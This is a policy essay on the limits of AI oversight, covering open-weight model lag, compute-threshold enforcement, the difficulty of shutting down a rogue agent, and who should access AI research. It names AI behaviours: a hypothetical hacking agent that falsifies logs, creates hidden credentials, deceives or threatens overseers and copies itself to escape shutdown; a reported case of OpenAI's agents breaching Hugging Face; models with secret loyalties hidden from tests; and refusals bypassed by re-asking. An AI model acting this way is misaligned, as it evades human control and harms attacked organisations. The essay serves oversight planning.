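In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the day when a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

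Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted a model as having caught up if the remaining difference in scores could be due to chance. When it required a higher score, the lag was six months.

The true gap may be wider, because developers can train their models for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones.

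AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated, undefended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

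These lags run from one public release to another. A developer may have had the ability in an internal model for months before the first release. If it told the authority straight away, the authority would have those extra months to prepare. If the authority learned of the ability only at launch, it might have three to seven months before somebody published a model that could do the same. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the draft bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, would take 18 months to begin.

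However, the lag is partly a matter of choice. Moonshot and Z.ai could stop publishing their best weights, or governments could forbid publication. Officials in Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Five holders or fifty

Suppose *N* organisations hold human-level AI and the authority has a probability *v* of seeing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it sees them all is *v*^*N*. With *v* = 0.95, that chance falls quickly as *N* grows.

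| Holders | Chance that all are visible | Average number hidden | Visibility each would need for a 95% chance of seeing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.25 | 99.0% |
| 20 | 36% | 1 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 2.5 | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that every holder is equally easy to see, but later holders will probably be smaller and less well known than the first five. If the authority had a 95% chance of seeing each of the first five but only an 80% chance for each of the other 45, its chance of seeing all 50 would be about one in 30,000.

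It also assumes that the authority's chance of seeing one holder doesn't depend on whether it sees the others, which matters a great deal with 50 holders. If the authority relied on a single method, such as tracking chips, it might see all 50 when the method worked and miss all 50 when it failed. Its chance of seeing everyone would then be 95%. If holders instead took turns hiding so that at least one was always out of sight, the chance would be zero. With five holders, the chance of seeing all of them stays between 75% and 95% however their individual chances are related.

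The authority also has to know how many holders there are. An official who had found 47 holders could not tell from this formula whether there were more.

### How small could a training run become?

Suppose that training a certain model today takes 20,000 H100s running for five months, or about 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier for the military's chips. If better methods cut the computing power needed for the same capability to a third every year, the number of chips needed after *n* years is 20,000/3^*n*. After five years, that is 20,000/243, or about 82.

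| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Chips after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10,000 | 2,500 | 625 |
| Threefold | 6,700 | 740 | 82 |
| Tenfold | 2,000 | 20 | Less than 1 |

The calculation holds the type of chip and the length of the run fixed, though faster chips would reduce the numbers further. It also assumes that the rate stays the same for five years, that the new methods reach everyone, and that small developers can get good enough training data. It counts only the final run, not the experiments before it.

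The threefold rate comes from research on models released between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI reported it as a halving of the computing power needed about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Based on that interval alone, the number of chips needed after five years could be anywhere from 5 to about 1,000.

Newer estimates mostly show a faster fall and are even less certain. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a 16- to 60-fold fall each year for developers catching up with a capability others already have. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

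At the tenfold rate, one H100 could do the whole run in about a month by the fifth year. That is hard to believe, if only because the model might not fit in the chip's memory. According to Ho, some improvements also work better in larger runs, so small developers might not get the full saving. In one study, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 in a very small run and by a factor of 26 in a run 30 times as large. So 82 may be too low for someone working on that scale, although distillation from a stronger model could bring the number back down.

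Even at the threefold rate, the run in the example would soon fall below fixed legal limits. It would drop below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after a little over two years. After five years it would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what MIRI's draft treaty allows under monitoring. One 16-chip site could then complete the run in about 26 months. If the United States had 235,000 places where such a site could be hidden, as Parshall estimates, inspectors would have to visit about 104,000 of them a year for a 95% chance of finding it before the run finished.

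Using a given capability is getting cheaper too. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, the average task cost $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. The prices include different profit margins, so the cost of running the models may not have fallen 45-fold, but a buyer would pay the advertised price.

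### Which controls fail first

An authority could respond by lowering its compute threshold every year. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how far it could go before its controls stopped working. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

- stop the owners of registered chips from breaking the rules
- make sure that every new chip goes to a registered site
- find the chips that are already hidden

For each task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which a control stops working. For example, a satellite search might work for a rule that only a huge data centre could break but be useless for one that a single room of computers could break.

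There is no obvious point at which monitoring registered chips would stop working, because inspectors watch each chip individually. A lower threshold makes monitoring more expensive, since more owners could break the rules, but inspectors can still see every registered chip.

Tracking new chips also works well while so few factories can make them. A factory for leading AI chips is too large and complicated to build secretly today. If a dangerous training run needed far less computing power, a simpler factory making slower chips might be enough. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be bigger and easier to find than the site where its chips would run, so searches for hidden computing sites would fail before control of factories did.

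That search gets harder as the threshold falls, because smaller sites give off fewer clues and more ordinary buildings look like them. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. It also needs fewer staff and leaves fewer permits and sales records than a larger site. At the threefold rate, the 20,000-chip run would become too small for satellites to find reliably after about eight months, and small enough to fit in the shipping container within five years.

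Existing treaty proposals would cap training compute at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If states chose 10²⁷ and training efficiency tripled every year, they would have to lower the limit to 10²⁴ within about six years to keep the same capability out of reach. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions such as research bans could slow the decline in the limit.

The analysis covers specialised AI chips but not the graphics cards in ordinary gaming computers. It also leaves out legal and political obstacles, and assumes that each state enforces the rules honestly at home. So the controls could fail earlier than the technical analysis implies.

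### Why running a model is harder to see than training it

All three tasks concern chips, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. In their study for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues show how an authority could lose track of a running model even if its developer was well known and had never published the model's weights.

In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading closed model and trains it further for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the altered model on rented equipment in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees.

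The table applies their six-step ladder to this case. In the example, the first three steps have already failed. The last three could fail for the reasons Colgan and colleagues give.

| Step | Who would have to act | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the firm using the model | The agent gives the firm false logs |
| Cut its network access and credentials | The firm or its cloud provider | The agent has made credentials that nobody has listed |
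| Shut down the model | The developer | The licence gives the developer no control over the altered copy |
| Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Many private companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent has computing power abroad |

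An official with a complete list of AI developers would have found the original company on it but would not have known that the altered agent existed. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help either, since it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. That might include the original developer, which could not stop the agent, but not the firm that could.

Six steps that each have only a small chance of failing are not necessarily safe, because the failures may not be independent. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause several at once by deceiving the people who watch it, persuading or threatening those who could stop it, and taking over the computers that would carry out the order.

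The official might eventually get a court order to disconnect the data centre. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports the study's warning that this could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Cutting the power works only if

time to detect + time to get and carry out the order < time to copy.

If an agent could reach its own weights, it could send a one-terabyte copy of them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The copy would still need chips to run on. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown would probably fail against an agent that moved faster than the authorities, but argue that it could still be useful against a less mobile one on known hardware.

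### Nobody can recall a downloaded file

An authority can't shut down an open-weight model by ordering the developer to withdraw it. The June order against Fable worked because Anthropic controlled access to the model. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have removed them from its website, and a government could have told Hugging Face to do the same, but neither could have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

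AISI describes the loss of control over a published model as permanent. Users can remove the model's safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers usually got past the refusal by asking again.

Published models can already do harm. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 the code for Firefox browser security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year. If that pattern continued after someone built human-level AI, a person could eventually run something comparable at home, and an authority that tracked only specialised AI chips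 would not detect it.

### Can the number of holders stay small?

The switch-off argument could still hold if something limited human-level AI to a few organizations. The best reason to think this might happen is that chip production is concentrated. Tracking new chips from the factory would partly preserve the assumption that few organizations have human-level AI, because large training runs would stay visible even after methods improved.

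Chip tracking would also limit what people could do with a model they kept hidden. A group with 16 chips might run a few copies, while a company with a million chips could run a vast number. But one copy may be enough to plan an attack or help somebody make a weapon, and chip tracking does nothing about copies on hardware that people already own.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could use the chip supply to restrict countries that refused to join. With the United States, China and their close allies as members, it could deny outsiders advanced chips, the machines that make them and remote access to its data centres. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring. Those that stayed out would face trade restrictions. If one of these countries moved towards superintelligence, the coalition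 could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling that country's hardware.

Under the plan, members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and would offer safer jobs to former AI developers. These measures deal with a danger that chip controls do not address, which is that a few experts could move abroad and greatly speed up another country's programme.

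The MIRI team admits that companies outside the coalition could undercut those inside it, which would give members' businesses a reason to lobby against joining. It also admits that outsiders could keep improving their algorithms until they needed so few chips that the coalition's advantage disappeared, although it expects this to take a country with little computing power many years. The time depends heavily on the rate of progress. If the computing power needed for a given result fell threefold each year, a country with a thousandth of the coalition's computing power could match the coalition's present training runs after about six years. If it fell tenfold each year, the country would need three years, provided the new methods reached it.

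The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek forbidden weapons. North Korea is a worrying example because it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. By the team's own argument, a single project that reached superintelligence could make everyone else's restraint pointless.

A working coalition would make the assumption hold, because there would be few holders and inspectors could watch them. But it would have to form before anybody published the weights of a human-level model, because it could stop further progress but could not take that model back. Open-weight models are three to seven months behind the leading models, so governments that waited for the first public human-level system before negotiating would probably be too late, unless they could quickly persuade every developer to stop publishing weights.

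A more modest hope is that only the strongest systems need to stay with a few holders. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This gap in capability could grow even if open models stayed the same number of months behind. Mozilla estimates that they lag by about 4.4 months and calculates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If progress sped up so that task length doubled every month, the same lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long.

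This supports only the narrower assumption that an authority could see what the most powerful AI can do. That would be enough if the main danger were a system that could overpower all others, since a model several months behind might lose to those ahead of it. It would not be enough if a system becomes dangerous once it can do a particular thing, such as shut down a hospital's computers, because a published model with that ability stays dangerous however far ahead the leaders get. Human-level AI is also a fixed level of ability, so followers can reach it while the leaders move beyond it.

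### Preparing for systems nobody can see

Society could instead make itself harder to harm. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. One practical step, suggested by the Firefox result, is to get security fixes to users sooner after publishing the code.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different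 targets, since a technology company with skilled engineers can respond much faster than a small hospital.

People who plan for resilience accept that some dangerous systems will stay hidden from any authority that could switch them off, and they try to limit the damage. That may be wise, but anyone who relies on this approach has given up the claim that people could simply shut down any dangerous AI.

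Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A company can fix a software flaw in days and send the fix to everyone, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and give to billions of people. Either way, defenders benefit from the lag only if they learn early what the leading models can do, so they would need developers to disclose dangerous capabilities even if nobody intended to shut the models down.

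## Should a few officials see everything, or should the public see it too?

The switch-off argument usually leaves oversight to a small group, such as a few officials with security clearances. But thousands of other people could examine the same evidence, even if only that small group had the power to order a shutdown.

### The case for a small group

The need for speed is a reason to let only a few people decide on a shutdown. If an AI agent can copy itself abroad in two hours, there is no time for a public debate about stopping it. But others could watch without slowing the decision down, so speed is not a reason to limit who sees the information.

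Leaks are a better reason for secrecy. Every extra person with access could leak the details of an unfixed software flaw or a secret test. Training methods are especially hard to protect because a researcher can memorise them. If a better method leaked, an undeclared project could do more with the chips it already had.

Governments have kept technical secrets for long periods. The US government has restricted what experts may publish about military radar since the Second World War, as one commenter pointed out in an online discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the pause scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The commenter would station Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American AI laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Only people with security clearances could learn advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. This arrangement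 would slow research drastically, which the commenter considers most of the benefit.

Another participant objected that the two governments would be better placed than anyone else to run a secret project. If their inspectors learned of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each government could use it without the other knowing. The commenter replied that it would still be better for two governments to have the method than for everyone to have it. That may be true, but then everyone else's safety would depend on those two governments.

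### Officials who have to ask the company

Officials who can't share what they see can't get a second opinion on it. According to the scenario, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would then work for the companies the officials were supposed to regulate.

METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has had similar trouble. A METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that when the group assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, it had to send the companies specific questions, each with an obvious link to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people couldn't read, but not for a full description of how the company trained it. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked.

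Lawyers and press officers at the companies reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR staff could discuss them. Once the group could talk to other researchers, those researchers raised many points the group had not considered.

An authority with legal powers could demand the blueprints, but it would still need enough people who understand them. That is already a problem for the EU's AI Office.

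### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to seize power with AI. A small group of overseers would probably include some of these people.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to run the government. Davidson and colleagues think that AI could remove this need once it surpassed top experts in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. They describe three ways this could happen:

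- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only that leader.
- Someone who controlled a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it would hide during tests. If it helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems used by the army.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or take over military robots.

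The third depends most directly on who has access. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. Even a million expert assistants would be far more than any plotter could recruit in secret. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

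This would take AI much more capable than today's, and the first two routes also need governments or armies to have adopted it. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would try. An inspector who can only read test results can't command a million AI workers. The danger is greater if overseers can run the models themselves, as thorough testing requires, and nobody outside can check what they use them for.

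### Four ways to arrange access

*AI 2040* describes a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the two countries inspect each other's data centres. It compares four ways of deciding who else sees the research.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | What stays secret | Progress in methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | Everyone can see nearly all code, experiments and training runs | Model weights, much of the training data and a few other details | 67% |
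| Filtered reports | American and Chinese auditors see the research; the public may get edited reports | Whatever the two governments remove | 47% |
| Sealed research sites | Only the researchers and auditors living on the site see the research | Nearly everything except the finished models | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale research | Inspectors count chips and visit sites, without reading code | Little, because large-scale research has stopped | No estimate |

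Under public research, companies would still own their laboratories, but each laboratory would log everything that happened there. Nobody, including the company's own staff, could look at the weights directly. Anyone could ask for other information, such as code or an AI's written reasoning, and whatever left the laboratory would go into a public record. Members of the public could also buy computing time there to run their own experiments on unfinished models.

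The sites would send out only about one megabyte of data a second to stop thieves from smuggling out the weights. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that stealing a model over the network would take decades. But at that rate, a thief who could use the whole connection could send one of today's top open-weight models in about 12 days. A model's files would have to be hundreds of times larger for the theft to take decades.

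With filtered reports, researchers would work inside a guarded site but could go home. The authors expect most leaks to come from researchers taking what they had learned with them. Sealed sites would prevent this by forbidding researchers and auditors to leave or send messages. But outsiders would then have to trust the auditors almost completely, because they would get too little information to check the auditors' work.

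The ban resembles MIRI's proposed halt. It would be the easiest to inspect without exposing secrets, but companies couldn't train new models.

### Why the authors would publish the research

Openness makes declared projects easier to judge, but it also reveals their methods to undeclared projects. The authors still prefer openness because they worry more about bad regulation than about undeclared projects, which they expect to have few chips.

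If a company claims that a new model is safe and its research is public, academics and rivals can look for mistakes, and a court can compare the regulator's decision with the evidence. Cheating would also be harder, because the company couldn't predict what thousands of strangers might look for in its logs. Anyone who trained a secret loyalty into a model would risk leaving evidence of it in those logs.

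Plan A also predicts that openness would slow the race. Companies now have a reason to develop models whose reasoning people can't read, if those models would outperform their competitors'. They would have less reason to do so if competitors could copy the method at once. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagrees with parts of the plan but welcomed its push for transparency.

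The authors call their leak estimates very rough and say that they are not security experts. Still, a calculation shows what the estimates could mean. Suppose better methods make declared projects three times as efficient each year, or 27 times after three years. If a fraction *f* of that progress leaks, a hidden project becomes 27^*f* times as efficient:

- 9.1 times with public research
- 4.7 times with filtered reports
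- 1.6 times with sealed sites

With public research, 10,000 hidden chips could then do what 91,000 could do with the old methods.

This assumes that research moves at the same speed under all three arrangements. The authors would deal with leaks mainly by having fewer new methods to leak, and they think companies would invest less in methods they had to give away. Openness would have to slow progress by about 30% to help a hidden project no more than filtered reports would, and by about 79% to help it no more than sealed sites would.

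Openness might not slow progress at all. Researchers often like to publish, and AI companies have attracted good ones by letting them. Romeo Dean, who worked on the scenario, found this argument compelling when an interviewer put it to him. He conceded that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulation rather than openness alone. The case for openness therefore depends more on whether governments would enforce limits.

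The authors also acknowledge that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they would have to publish the results.

### What publication could make worse

Davidson has criticised the plan too, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan would require companies to publish new methods even if governments then banned their use. Over the years, the banned methods would accumulate in public, and a cheating country could use them all at once.

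The plan also lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. Davidson calculates that it would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040, which would leave an authority very little time to use what it could see.

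The plan relies on deterrence. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China's would be in Canada. If either country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres. Davidson doubts that it would attack, because the cheater could retaliate and both would suffer huge economic losses. He would rather restrict the growth of computing power and let methods improve slowly, although he admits that methods leak more easily than chips. He remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

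Publication also can't be reversed. A reader of the scenario argued that, with so much uncertainty, governments should prefer policies they can reverse. The history of arms control supports this. Alexander notes that New START expired in 2026 and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed, everything published under it would remain public.

Even if everyone could see the evidence, somebody would have to decide what to do about it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points to a 2031 episode in the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while it works. American regulators think it is too dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives in. The essay objects that a treaty should provide a better way to settle disputes, especially when each country can destroy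 the other's data centres.

One of the scenario's authors replied that they would gladly adopt a better procedure, but that openness would improve on the present even without one. That last point seems fair, but two governments might not sign such a risky agreement without knowing how it would settle disputes.

Regulators could also miss important evidence because they have too much else to review. Another reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model slightly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator's 200 staff are also handling complaints that a European model is biased against minorities and that an ocean data centre harms fish. By the time they notice signs that the method makes models less trustworthy, other companies have copied it.

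### Would the United States and China agree?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats each government as if it had the other's strengths. China can direct companies and build quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise but is less able to direct companies quickly.

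The authors think China would agree to a deal because it is losing the race and a deal would guarantee it a tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Chinese leaders would see it that way, because it puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. One of the authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both countries must want a deal at the same time, and each may lose interest when it thinks it is ahead.

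Mowshowitz considers a similar worry, that China might accept equality but not permanent second place, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. He agrees that it would be difficult at best to find terms both would accept. He also notes that governments sometimes make deals that seemed impossible until a crisis changed their minds.

The United States would have to make its leading companies give up extremely valuable secrets. The METR researcher likes the idea of full openness but thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that governments may ignore the plan, but he told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would actually be good.

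Other critics fear that the plan would let governments see too much of what the public does. Officials would be able to monitor most AI use, and by 2040 people might rely on AI for nearly everything. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would be guaranteed to run without providers keeping records of conversations, and as many as 100 billion could run without that guarantee. The author who replied argued that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. The plan would still work with far more private use, the author said, but governments would have to choose to allow it.

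### Giving several rivals the same access

One compromise is to give the same access to several bodies that distrust one another. These might include American and Chinese auditors, a committee of legislators, engineers from a rival company and an independent group such as METR. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access to the AI itself in a similar way, so that no small group has sole use of the most powerful models.

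Suppose each body has a 30% chance of missing or covering up an abuse of power and a 10% chance each year of leaking an important method.

| Bodies with access | Chance that all miss or hide the abuse | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 41% |

Going by these invented figures, a few extra bodies could make abuse much harder to hide but also lead to more leaks. But the table assumes that the bodies act independently. Three offices that answer to the same president might protect the public little better than one, and staff in all three could still leak.

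Rival companies have reason to report one another, but they may all play down a danger that could bring stricter rules for the whole industry. The American and Chinese governments could also agree to keep secrets from everyone else. So at least one body would need to be independent of both governments and the industry, and have a legal right to warn the public without anyone's permission. A leader might still shut this body down, and Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards.

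The bodies could limit leaks by testing models inside the data centre and taking away only the results. That would let them measure what a model could do without learning how the company had trained it. But Davidson and colleagues recommend also examining the training data and code to look for secret loyalties. Some outsiders would therefore have to learn the company's training methods, and could take that knowledge to an undeclared project.

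One clear advantage of shared access over publication is that governments could start with a few bodies and publish more later if those bodies failed to catch mistakes or abuse. But the people with the power to widen access might benefit from keeping it narrow.

A law could reduce this problem by specifying in advance which events would give more people access to the records. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has made a similar proposal for slowing AI down, in which people who disagree about the danger would agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them all more open to a pause. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep such an agreement, because people have already ignored many events that they once called red lines.
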